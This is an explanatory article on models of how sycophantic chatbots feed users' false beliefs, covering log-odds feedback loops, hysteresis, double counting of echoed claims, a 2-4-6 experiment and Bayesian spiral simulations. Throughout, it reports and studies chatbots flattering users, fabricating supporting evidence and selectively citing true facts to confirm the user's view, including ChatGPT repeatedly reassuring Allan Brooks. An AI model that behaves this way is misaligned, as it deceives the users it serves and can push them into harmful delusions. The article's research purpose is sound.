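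Other S-shaped curves can give similar results to tanh. Górecka, Foryś and Piotrowska (2015), in *Description of the emotional states of communicating people by mathematical model*, used any curve that is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides. When the product of influences is no greater than the product of resistances, there is one steady state. Above that level there can be three, two of them stable, with the threshold between them. Their model builds on work by the psychologist John Gottman, who scored the positive and negative messages of 73 troubled married couples turn by turn during a 15-minute conversation. In the equations he and the mathematician James Murray proposed, each partner's next score depends on their own last score and the other's, much as in the linear loop above. The scores in those equations and the moods in Górecka and colleagues' model are not probabilities,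 and neither set of equations predicts how sure a person would become.

### The same analysis in log-odds

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, wrote equations of this type for conviction itself, borrowing their types of user and bot from the Bayesian model of Chandra and colleagues. They start with a user who has no chatbot and gives probability p to a delusional view and 1 − p to an objective one. Probability leaks from the objective view to the delusional one at a rate r1, and back again at a rate r2:

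dp/dt = r1 × (1 − p) − r2 × p

Left alone, this user settles at p = r1/(r1 + r2), which is 50% when the rates are equal and 60% when r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.4.

Let H be the log-odds of the delusional view, so that H is positive when the user leans towards it. Near certainty, a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds, and the conversion requires dividing the equation by p(1 − p). The right-hand side becomes r1/p − r2/(1 − p). Since 1/p equals 1 + e^(−H) and 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + e^H, we can write it entirely in terms of H. Ghosh and colleagues then add the chatbot's contribution, aH, which gives:

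dH/dt = aH − r2·e^H + r1·e^(−H) − r2 + r1

The gain a is the product of the echo gain, which measures how strongly the replies mirror the user's leaning, and the flattery gain, which measures how far the validation affects the user's judgement. These correspond roughly to β and α in the linear loop. Setting either gain to zero breaks the loop, so a user who is unaffected by flattery is as safe as one whose chatbot never flatters.

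When r1 and r2 both equal r, the exponential terms pull a user near H = 0 back towards 50% at a rate of about 2r × H, while the chatbot pushes the user away from 50% at a rate of a × H. The loop gain is therefore a/(2r). If it is below 1, every user returns to 50%, but if it is above 1, 50% becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one on each side.

With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and the stable states are the solutions of aH = (e^H − e^(−H))/2. The last column of the table shows how strong a steady contrary push, in log-odds per unit of time, has to be to dislodge a user from the delusional state:

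| Gain a | Confidence in the delusional view | Push needed to dislodge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 83.5% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 96% | 4.4 |

Confidence rises slowly with the gain, and a user would need a gain of about 11 to reach 99%. The strength of evidence needed to change the user's mind rises much faster, increasing more than 13-fold from the first row to the last. In this model, two people who sound almost equally convinced could differ greatly in how hard they are to persuade otherwise.

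The equations are symmetric around 50%, so each of these states has a counterpart at 16.5%, 10% or 4%. The echo alone also makes a user who starts slightly below 50% unduly sure that the claim is false.

Saturation has a different source here than in Baumann and colleagues' model. The user's own tendency to revert increases exponentially with H and stops the growth, while the chatbot's push, aH, never levels off.

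### When a belief gets stuck

Most people do not start out evenly balanced between a delusion and the truth. Take a mildly sceptical user with r1 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.6, who would settle at 40% confidence without the chatbot. As the gain a rises from zero, the chatbot at first only echoes this scepticism. Ghosh and colleagues show that a second stable state is impossible unless a² > 4 × r1 × r2, which here means a > 0.98. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and solving their full conditions for these rates shows that the delusional state appears only when a reaches about 1.68, when it emerges suddenly at 72% confidence.

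At a gain of 2, the sceptical user's belief has two stable states, settling at 7% if it starts below a threshold of 61% and at 84% if it starts above. The chatbot's sycophancy alone cannot carry the belief over this threshold. Something else has to, such as a striking coincidence or a persuasive video, and the loop then sustains the belief.

This creates hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its old state when the cause of the change goes away. Suppose the sceptical user is 84% sure and the company gradually makes its chatbot less sycophantic. When the gain reaches 1.7, down from 2, the user is still 75% sure. A new user would now have to start above 69% to become convinced, up from 61%, so the change protects new users better than it helps those already convinced. Once the gain drops just below 1.68, the delusional state vanishes and the user's confidence falls to about 9%. If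 the company then restores the old gain, the user's confidence stays low.

The evenly balanced user shows no hysteresis of this kind. As the gain falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.1, confidence drops from 90% to 83.5% to 68%, and it reaches 50% at a gain of 1. If the gain rises again, confidence climbs back through the same values, although a small nudge at 50% can send the user toward the opposite belief instead.

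Even this user can get stuck if the outside evidence changes while the gain stays above the threshold. With a = 2, a steady contrary push first lowers confidence from 90% to 79%. Once the push passes 0.90, confidence drops to about 8%, and only an equal push in the other direction would restore the belief. This drop is an instance of Górecka and colleagues' general result that a large enough shift in either party's baseline removes the extra steady states. If the gain is below the threshold, each push gives only one steady state, and when the evidence stops, conviction returns to its earlier level.

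Brooks's belief also held firm against his brother and then collapsed quickly, which resembles the drop from 79% to 8%. This is weak evidence of hysteresis, because a single piece of strong evidence would have the same effect on someone with no loop, and Gemini's verdict may have been such evidence. A better test is whether a belief returns once the person resumes talking to the first chatbot and the contrary evidence has faded from memory. Hysteresis predicts that it usually would not return.

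### Noise and outside evidence

Ghosh and colleagues then model a chatbot that can look up sources by adding the term −k × (μ + noise) to the equation, where k is how much importance the user gives the cited sources and μ is the average authenticity of those sources. Good sources provide the steady contrary push described above. The noise makes conviction fluctuate, so a user can cross the threshold by chance.

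In the model, conviction is like a ball on a landscape with two valleys, one delusional and one objective. A higher gain deepens the valleys, and the time noise takes to shake the ball out of one increases exponentially with its depth. With equal rates of 0.5 and the noise setting from one of the paper's examples, I calculate that raising the gain from 1.5 to 2 makes a chance escape several hundred times rarer.

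Chance affects the outcome most for users who begin near 50%. In one set of 50 simulated conversations, with a gain of 2.5 and a user slightly inclined to the delusional view, every run began within 0.05 of H = 0, but some ended in the delusional valley and others in the objective one. Ghosh and colleagues base a test for sycophancy on this result. A user who is unsure can open several conversations, each with a slightly different initial leaning. If the chatbot gives conflicting evidence across them, it may be following the user. Asking for a reality check within one long conversation, as Brooks did, is a weaker test, because by then the conversation is already deep in one valley.

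Better sources help only if the chatbot selects them impartially. A factual sycophant says only true things but picks those that support the user's view. Ghosh and colleagues represent this by setting μ = −bH, where b is the strength of the selection. The evidence term then becomes +kbH, which has the same form as the echo, so the total gain rises from a to a + kb. A user with equal rates of 0.5 and a gain of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. If k = 0.5 and b = 1, paying attention to the citations raises the total gain to 1.3, and the user can end up 78% sure of the delusional view. A user who ignored the citations would have stayed at 50%.

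This step also shows that the model defines μ loosely. If μ measures authenticity, it should not turn negative when a chatbot cites only true facts. μ is better read as the direction in which the selected evidence points, whether or not each item is accurate.

The network model by Ghosh and colleagues, published in July 2026, combines this equation with the pull of a user's neighbours. As the few well-connected people move towards the truth, they pull everyone else harder in that direction, until the delusional steady state disappears and the whole network tips. The paper derives a formula for how long this takes. It also compares interventions with the same budget, defined as the share of links that lead to informed people multiplied by the speed at which those people change their minds. A few very well-connected people who change quickly work better than many who change slowly, provided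 that their initial confidence in the false belief is higher than the network's at the tipping point. The formula matched simulations on most types of network but failed on those where a person's contacts mostly know one another, as is common in real friendships.

### What depends on the choice of equation

Ghosh and colleagues chose their rates, gains and noise for illustration rather than measuring them, and their unit of time could be a message or a month. Nobody can therefore say whether a real user and chatbot are above or below a = 2r. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used real chat logs to estimate how strongly each party's messages influence later ones. However, their labels record what a message endorses, not how strongly its writer believes it, so those estimates cannot be used directly in this model.

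The assumption that the user drifts back toward 50% is also questionable. With both rates at 0.5, someone who is 99.9% sure and stops using the chatbot falls to 68% within one unit of time. The surer this user is, the faster the log-odds fall. That may suit a belief like Brooks's, which seems to have needed constant validation, but it describes a clinical delusion poorly, because a delusion persists without validation. Ghosh and colleagues describe the user below the threshold as a rational Bayesian, but a Bayesian who receives no new evidence does not drift back to 50%.

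The original equation makes the chatbot's response proportional to H "for mathematical tractability". The exact confidence levels depend on this assumption. If the response instead levels off, as a × tanh(H), the threshold remains at a gain of a = 1 for rates of 0.5, but a gain of 2 produces 79% confidence instead of 90%, and a gain of 4 produces 89% instead of 96%. Hysteresis also depends on the assumption. If a chatbot ignored faint leanings and endorsed only firm ones, even an evenly balanced user could get stuck in a belief that persisted after a modest cut in the gain.

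The two stable states also depend on the assumption that the chatbot mirrors doubt as faithfully as belief. Under that assumption, a user at 40% hears arguments against the claim and ends up near the objective state. But ChatGPT reassured Brooks every time he expressed doubt. If the chatbot instead adds a push of 2 towards the claim whatever the user thinks, and the rates are 0.5, there is a single stable state at 81% and no threshold. A user who starts at 5% and one who starts at 60% both end up there.

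Researchers could distinguish these two kinds of chatbot without studying delusional users. They could present a model with the same false claim at many levels of stated confidence, from firm disbelief to firm belief, and measure how strongly each reply supports or opposes it. If the model supports the claim when the user believes it and opposes it when the user doubts it, the bistable model is plausible. If the model supports the claim at every level, it pushes all users in the same direction, and a person's initial doubts would offer much less protection than the bistable model implies.

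## Echoed claims counted as new evidence

The loop-gain equations contain a number for how strongly validation raises a user's conviction, but they do not explain why validation should raise it. A reply that only repeats the user's claim adds no evidence for it. One explanation is that people lose track of where a claim came from, so when the chatbot repeats their own idea, they mistake it for outside support.

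Economists call this error persuasion bias, which *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines as a failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives. Engineers who combine sensor readings call it double counting. The paper models social networks, where one rumour can reach a person through several friends, and influence over a group depends on being well connected as well as on being accurate. A user and a chatbot can create repetition without such a network by passing the same claim back and forth hundreds of times.

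### The arithmetic of an echo

Suppose a user starts at even odds on a claim and finds one piece of evidence that favors it 3 to 1, which makes her 75% sure. She tells the chatbot, and its next four replies repeat the point. If she counts each repetition as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by three four more times and reaches 243 to 1, or 99.6%. In log-odds, she has added 1.1 five times instead of once.

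Each of the four echoes should get zero weight, because a pure echo is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, as is reassurance that would have come anyway. Both have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Many replies only partly echo the user, because a chatbot also draws on things the user doesn't know. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence partly dependent reports provide. In their setup, a source makes one observation, which may be wrong, and then issues several reports of it, each of which may add a new error. Any single report is right 65% of the time. A second report helps to show what the source observed, but not whether the observation was correct. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to, and how confident someone starting at 50% should become after receiving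 them.

| Correlation between reports | Value of second report | Value of third report | Value of all three | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

Someone who takes three exact copies for independent reports will therefore be 86% sure when 65% is right.

In these examples the claim stays fixed, but a sycophantic chatbot restates the user's latest view, so the error compounds. If she treats each reply as an independent opinion as strong as her current one, her log-odds double with every exchange. Starting at odds of 3 to 1, she moves to 9 to 1 after the first reply, 81 to 1 after the second, and 6,561 to 1 after the third.

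If the user partly discounts the chatbot's view, this growth slows but doesn't stop. If she gives that view a tenth of full weight, her log-odds grow by 10% per exchange, which takes her from 75% confidence to about 95% after ten exchanges and past 99.9% after twenty. Her conviction stops growing only if it fades between exchanges at least as fast as the chatbot's echo adds to it.

Averaging models don't capture this effect. Under DeGroot's rule, a user and a chatbot that both assign a claim 80% probability stay at 80%. But suppose both started from even odds, and the user thinks the chatbot reached 80% from separate evidence. The user will then multiply the two odds of 4 to 1 and move to 16 to 1, or about 94%. That would be the right response to a colleague who had investigated the claim independently.

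The same thing happens with estimates of a quantity. Suppose a user expects his business idea to earn $100,000 a year, give or take $40,000, and the chatbot repeats his figure in 15 replies. The average of the 16 identical estimates is still $100,000. But the error in an average of independent estimates shrinks with the square root of their number, so if he counts all 16 as independent, he will divide his margin of error by four and think his figure is good to within $10,000.

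### Whether people discount repeats

Experiments suggest that people often fail to discount repeated claims. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann reported in 2019 that people tend to neglect correlation between the signals they receive. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to conversations with AI. It also cites earlier work by the psychologist Kimberlee Weaver and others, in which one person repeating an opinion could sound like several people, even to listeners who knew that the statements shared a source.

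Repetition can also strengthen belief without people counting sources. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate how true 60 statements were in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to repeated statements, whether those were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by fluency: a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) reviews later studies that found the effect for fake news after a single exposure, for conspiracy theories, and for claims that contradict what people already know.

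In most of this research, the claims come from someone other than the participant. A user who typed an idea ten minutes ago may well recognise it in the reply, and if she does, an exact echo should affect her less than a repeated headline would. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people double count in general than that double counting explains delusional spirals.

### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

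A chatbot can also echo a belief by supplying new examples that fit it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that such examples can make a careful reasoner more confident without bringing her closer to the truth.

Suppose a user has to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She considers two rules equally likely: the narrow rule "even numbers going up by two" and the broad rule "any even numbers". Suppose also that half of all examples of the broad rule go up by two. If the broad rule is true and the chatbot draws examples from it at random, each example has a 1 in 2 chance of breaking the narrow rule, and the chance that five examples all fit the narrow rule is only 1 in 32. Batista and Griffiths show more generally that unbiased examples lead a Bayesian user to the truth, if the truth is among the possibilities she considers.

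A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from her guess instead. If she guesses the narrow rule, it offers 8-10-12. Every example under the narrow rule goes up by two, but only half of those under the broad rule do, so she doubles her odds and becomes 67% sure. If she keeps the same guess, five such examples make her 97% sure, even though the chatbot would have offered the same examples whichever rule was true.

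Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users makes no progress on average. In this example, half of the users guess the narrow rule and rise to 67% confidence in it. The other half guess the broad rule. Half of those receive an example that goes up by two and also rise to 67%. The rest receive one that doesn't, so they rule out the narrow rule. Three quarters of the users are now at 67% and a quarter are at zero, which averages to 50%, where they began. If they all continue to guess each rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it, half will eventually become certain of the narrow rule and half of the broad one.

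This user is not attached to her own idea and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Her only mistake is to assume that the examples are drawn from the world, when the chatbot chose them based on her guess. If she knew this, she would give them no weight.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of this puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People tend to guess a rule that is too narrow and then test only sequences that fit their guess, which can never reveal the mistake. In this version, the true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences.

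The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. When they told it how to choose sequences, they also required the sequences to follow the true rule, so the chatbot never needed to lie.

| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Run the task, with no guidance on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
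| Break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Use a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, but they lost the most confidence because the sequences kept contradicting their guesses. A user who chooses a chatbot by how confident it makes her feel would therefore choose badly.

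The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming sequences, 8.4% against 14.1%, could easily be due to chance. The difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Also, about 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the most frustrated people dropped out, the random group's results may look better than they should.

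A rise of 5 to 10 points is small, but it followed only two new sequences. The median participant finished in under six minutes and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would keep adding up over weeks like those Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT.

### Misreading and selection

Double counting is easy to mistake for confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. In a 1999 model of this bias by the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag, a person receives a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, and sometimes misreads a signal against their current belief as supporting it.

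Suppose the signals are right 60% of the time and the person currently holds a false belief. The other 40% of signals support that belief. If the person also misreads more than one in six of the correct signals, over half of all signals will seem to support the false belief, and the belief will tend to grow stronger however much evidence arrives.

A user with this bias can become convinced of something false even if the chatbot is impartial. With the same chatbot, a user who only double counts would usually become too sure of the truth, because the evidence she overcounts would mostly be correct. She normally becomes convinced of something false only if the chatbot repeats or shares her errors. Dandekar and colleagues' biased listener, who discounts opposing views, is closer to Rabin and Schrag's person than to a double counter.

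The participants in the 2-4-6 experiment had a different problem. The sequences they saw were new and genuine, but they did not realize that the chatbot had chosen each one because it fitted their guess. Checking where a claim came from protects a user against double counting. It would not have helped these participants, because 8-10-12 really does obey the rule. They needed to know which sequences the chatbot had left out. A factual sycophant misleads its user in the same way.

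All of these errors can occur together in a real conversation. When ChatGPT told Brooks that his ideas were sound, it was partly repeating him and partly adding its own arguments, and a transcript does not show which convinced him.

### What hides an echo

When a chatbot rephrases a user's idea and adds details, it becomes harder to tell where the idea came from. The most detailed evidence on this comes from tests of language models rather than people.

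Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four language models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims when one outlet printed the text and 71% when three outlets printed the same text. For the larger phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Ten copies persuaded both models less often than three did, so the models were not simply adding up the reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report.

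Rewording the copies made them harder for some models to recognize. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the lies after three identical reports and 100% after three differently worded ones. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer lies when the reports were reworded, only 34%. Software that compares texts was worse at recognizing reworded copies. The detector from Metales et al. traced 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten.

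The researchers then tried to detect rewritten copies by checking whether a later report named any people, places or organisations that the earlier one did not. This check makes sense because journalists who work separately usually learn different things. In a stream of real news articles with false claims inserted, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when given every report. When the software kept only one report from each group of suspected copies, phi4 accepted 9% of false claims spread by plain copies and 14% of those spread by rewrites. But it accepted 34% when the rewrites contained invented details, because the software more often classified them as independent reports. People may similarly mistake a chatbot's reply for independent support when it returns their vague idea with equations and applications added.

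A repeated claim can also look like new evidence when it seems to come from a second source. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the lies when three outlets carried the same text, but none when one outlet carried it three times. A chatbot user can run into a similar problem by pasting a long conversation into another chatbot for a second opinion. When reporters tried this with Brooks's conversation, the other chatbots mostly continued the story.

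Warnings worked on only some models. Adding a note that all three copies came from one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero but made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. When the reports were reworded, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the lies despite a similar note.

### Repetition in the chatbot's context

These tests matter for the chatbot too. The conversation soon contains the user's claim, the chatbot's endorsements of it and the user's restatements. If the chatbot treats each restatement as further evidence, the two parties' errors multiply. For example, the user might start with odds of 3 to 1 that the claim is true, and the chatbot with no view, or 1 to 1. If each multiplies its own odds by the other's at every turn, the user reaches about 1.6 million to 1 after three replies, compared with 6,561 to 1 if the chatbot only mirrors her current odds.

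*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family showed an illusory truth effect, rating statements as truer after repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues tried a similar test on four newer, small models. Each model played a social media user and saw one statement in five successive news feeds, then rated it alongside new statements. Repetition made Gemma-3-4b rate the statement as truer. Qwen2.5-7B rated it higher on truth, importance, interest and sentiment, which looks more like a general preference for familiar statements. Llama-3.1-8B showed a small rise in truth ratings only, and GPT-5-nano showed none.

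Paraphrases of a single document can change a model's answer more often than distinct documents do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web documents that contradicted their initial answers to disputed questions. Paraphrases of one document eventually reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while distinct documents reversed 63% to 68%. However, when an answer changed, it took about two paraphrases on average, compared with fewer than 1.6 distinct documents.

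Each further repeat seems to have less effect. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found across twelve models that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than their separate effects would add up to. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which studied one language model persuading another, found that repeating a conclusion a few times greatly increased persuasion, but the exact number of repeats mattered little. Because of this saturation, the figure of 1.6 million to 1 is far more extreme than a real chatbot's behaviour is likely to produce.

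Stronger models can be much better at telling repeated claims from new evidence when the prompt states where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and measured how often each change in the reports altered the model's choice. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second person pass it on shifted them by 6. When the second person instead had a separate observation, the shift was 59 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol.

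In a harder test by Shao and colleagues, the models had to calculate the exact probability from reports with a stated degree of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. When three reports should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9, and two open-weight models counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. When the researchers described the dependence in words instead of giving exact figures, Opus matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on numbers the models no longer had.

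A simple rule such as "count each source once" did not solve the problem. It improved Haiku's answers when the reports were exact copies but made them worse when the reports were independent, because the rule discarded real evidence. It made Opus and Sol less accurate in every case except exact copies, where their answers were already right.

Models can also recognise a shared source but fail to account for it. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial, even though they could recognise the connection in a separate task. Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme gap in logic problems, where models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it went on to use it 93% to 100% of the time. A chatbot that can identify an echo when asked may therefore still be influenced by it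 in conversation.

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing the whole loop. They trained two small models to estimate probabilities from reports, then fed each model a series of reports that quoted the model's previous estimate and added no evidence. After eight reports, the models' log-odds had moved by about 1 on average, enough to turn 50% into 73% or 27%. They then trained new versions to keep their estimates steady when a report only passed on earlier evidence, which cut the movement by about 90%.

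They also simulated a person who repeats the model's conclusion back to it one to three times per round, more often when the model is confident and the person trusts it. After three rounds, the models with the extra training had drifted much less and still responded to new evidence. This shows that a chatbot doesn't have to join in the double counting. But the prompts specified which reports derived from which, while an ordinary chat shows only who wrote each message, not where the idea in it came from.

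## A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

The careful reasoner in Batista and Griffiths' analysis reaches wrong conclusions because she does not know how the chatbot chooses its examples. In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published a model of a user with the same gap in her knowledge, who has a simulated conversation of 100 rounds with a chatbot that flatters her only some of the time. Ghosh and colleagues call this model the first formal framework for delusional spirals.

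### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In every simulation the truth is that they are safe, and the false claim is that they are dangerous. She starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief.
2. The bot privately gathers two pieces of evidence. Each piece points to the truth with a probability of 60% and to the false claim with a probability of 40%.
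3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it chooses the report that will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of its two pieces at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues first study a naïve user, who takes every reply to be impartial and true. Evidence for the false claim would be 1.5 times as likely if the claim were true (60% rather than 40%), so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 whenever a reply supports the claim and divides them by 1.5 whenever a reply opposes it. If she starts at even odds, twelve more supporting replies than opposing ones raise her odds to 130 to 1, a probability of just over 99%.

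A conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes 99% sure of the false claim at any point in the 100 rounds, even if she later recovers. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, this threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on a false belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

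### Flattery, fabrication and selection

Even an impartial bot occasionally produces a catastrophic spiral, because the evidence can point the wrong way many times by chance. A bot that flatters in one reply out of ten produces significantly more of them. When the bot always flatters (π = 1), half of users become 99% sure of the false claim. Its replies depend only on what the user says, so the truth has no effect on where she ends up. The first opinion she voices correctly predicts which extreme she will reach about three times in four.

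This bot fabricates evidence when it has none that suits the user, so a bot that flatters more also says more that is false. To separate the effects of flattery and falsehood, Chandra and colleagues ran a second bot that fabricates at the same rate but chooses its fabrications at random. They also ran a factual sycophant, which can only choose between the two pieces of real evidence it has found. They intended it to represent a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources, but whose training still rewards user approval.

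Chandra and colleagues present most of their results as graphs. The approximate rates below come from a separate calculation with the same settings, and they assume that random fabrications favour each side equally often:

| Rate π | Fabricating sycophant | Random fabricator | Factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% | 15% |

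At π = 0.5, the sycophant and the random fabricator depart from impartial reporting equally often, but the sycophant causes six times as many catastrophic spirals. Most of the harm therefore comes from matching the fabrications to the user's opinion. The random fabricator still does some harm because the naïve user treats its random fabrications as evidence, so her belief shifts at random. In the simulations, too, the sycophant caused significantly more catastrophic spirals than the random fabricator at every π above zero.

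Restricting the sycophant to true statements prevents most of the spirals, but Chandra and colleagues found significantly more of them than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1.

### When a false belief feeds itself

These rates do not show the point at which a user's own conviction starts to drive the spiral, but we can calculate it from the paper's settings. The paper does not include this calculation. Let p be the probability the user assigns to the false claim, and L the corresponding log-odds. Each reply moves L up or down by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

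A fabricating sycophant supports whatever she voices. It therefore supports the false claim with probability p and opposes it with probability 1 − p, which moves L by an average of 2p − 1 steps. In terms of log-odds, 2p − 1 equals tanh(L/2). An impartial reply supports the false claim 40% of the time and opposes it 60% of the time, for an average of −0.2 steps. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the drift, or average change per round:

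drift = 0.405 × [π × tanh(L/2) − 0.2 × (1 − π)]

Since tanh never exceeds 1, the drift can be positive only if π > 0.2 × (1 − π), that is, π > 1/6. Below that value, the evidence moves even a user who is nearly certain of the false belief back towards the truth on average. If π is higher, confidence in the false belief tends to keep growing once it passes a threshold, which is 60% at π = 0.5.

If the user has just voiced the false claim, the factual sycophant can support her unless both of its pieces of evidence point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time. It supports the claim the other 64% of the time, so her belief moves an average of 0.28 steps toward the false claim. If she voices the truth, the bot supports the false claim only when both pieces favour it, which happens 16% of the time, so her belief moves an average of 0.68 steps toward the truth. The false belief can reinforce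 itself only if 0.28π is greater than 0.2 × (1 − π), which requires π to be above about 0.42.

| Rate π | Fabricating sycophant: feeds itself above | Factual sycophant: feeds itself above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | never |
| 0.2 | 90% | never |
| 0.3 | 73% | never |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

Every user starts at 50%, so she nearly always needs a chance run of misleading replies to reach these levels. At π = 0.5, three more validations than contradictions take her to 77%, past the 60% at which the fabricating sycophant's flattery outweighs the evidence. Below π = 1/6, she depends on chance all the way to 99%. Flattery still makes this easier by weakening the effect of the evidence, so the rate at π = 0.1 is about four times that of an impartial bot.

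Catastrophic spirals are counted the same way whether the bot is impartial or sycophantic, but they end differently. A user who reaches 99% confidence in a false claim with an impartial bot will almost certainly drift back if the conversation continues. With a fabricating sycophant at π = 0.5, fewer than one in a thousand such users would ever return to even odds. Their log-odds rise by about 0.16 per round, so another 100 rounds would multiply their odds by about ten million. The model puts no limit on this growth, whereas the equations with saturation settle at a finite level of conviction. The model is therefore better at explaining how a user comes to believe a false claim than at predicting how sure she ends up.

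Chandra and colleagues found that raising the user's initial confidence in the truth, or the threshold for a catastrophic spiral, lowered the rates but did not change how the conditions ranked. The tipping value of 1/6, however, depends on the quality of the evidence. If each piece points to the truth with probability q, the tipping value is (2q − 1)/(2q), which is 0.44 for q = 0.9 and never exceeds one half. So if a bot fabricates support in more than half of its replies, a user who is sure enough of a false claim will keep getting surer, however good the evidence in the other replies.

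The factual sycophant depends more on how many facts it can choose from. With only two, its support for a false belief never becomes self-reinforcing if each fact points to the truth more than about 71% of the time. But if it can choose from ten facts that are each 60% reliable, it will nearly always find one that suits the user, and its tipping value falls from 0.42 to about 0.17, almost the same as the fabricator's. A real chatbot can usually find many more than two facts about a subject, so the simulations probably make factual sycophants look safer than they would be with evidence of this quality.

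It is hard to say whether real chatbots exceed these values. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough range for π, based on tests of leading models that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary of those tests, the models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%, just below 1/6. Tests by Wang and colleagues are closer to the model's setup because the user simply stated an opinion. In those tests, seven families of models agreed with incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. None of these figures measures π exactly, because π is the probability that the chatbot chooses a reply to please the user, whatever the reply says. Still, the Wang result suggests that many chatbots are above the fabricator's tipping value, at least on questions like those in the tests.

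### How ideal is the user?

According to the paper's title, spirals occur "Even in Ideal Bayesians". The naïve user applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a false description of the bot. She cannot correct that description because she assigns zero probability to the bot flattering her.

An impartial bot supports the opinion the user has just voiced at most 60% of the time, so the chance that it would do so twenty times in a row is below one in 27,000. At π = 1, the fabricating sycophant supports her every time. A user who had considered flattery even slightly possible would become suspicious long before the twentieth reply, but the naïve user only becomes surer of her opinion. Her spirals show that good reasoning cannot compensate for misplaced trust, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

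Chandra and colleagues anticipate this objection by modeling a second, informed user. She knows that the bot may be sycophantic and how it would choose its replies if it were, but she does not know π, so she starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both the claim and the bot.

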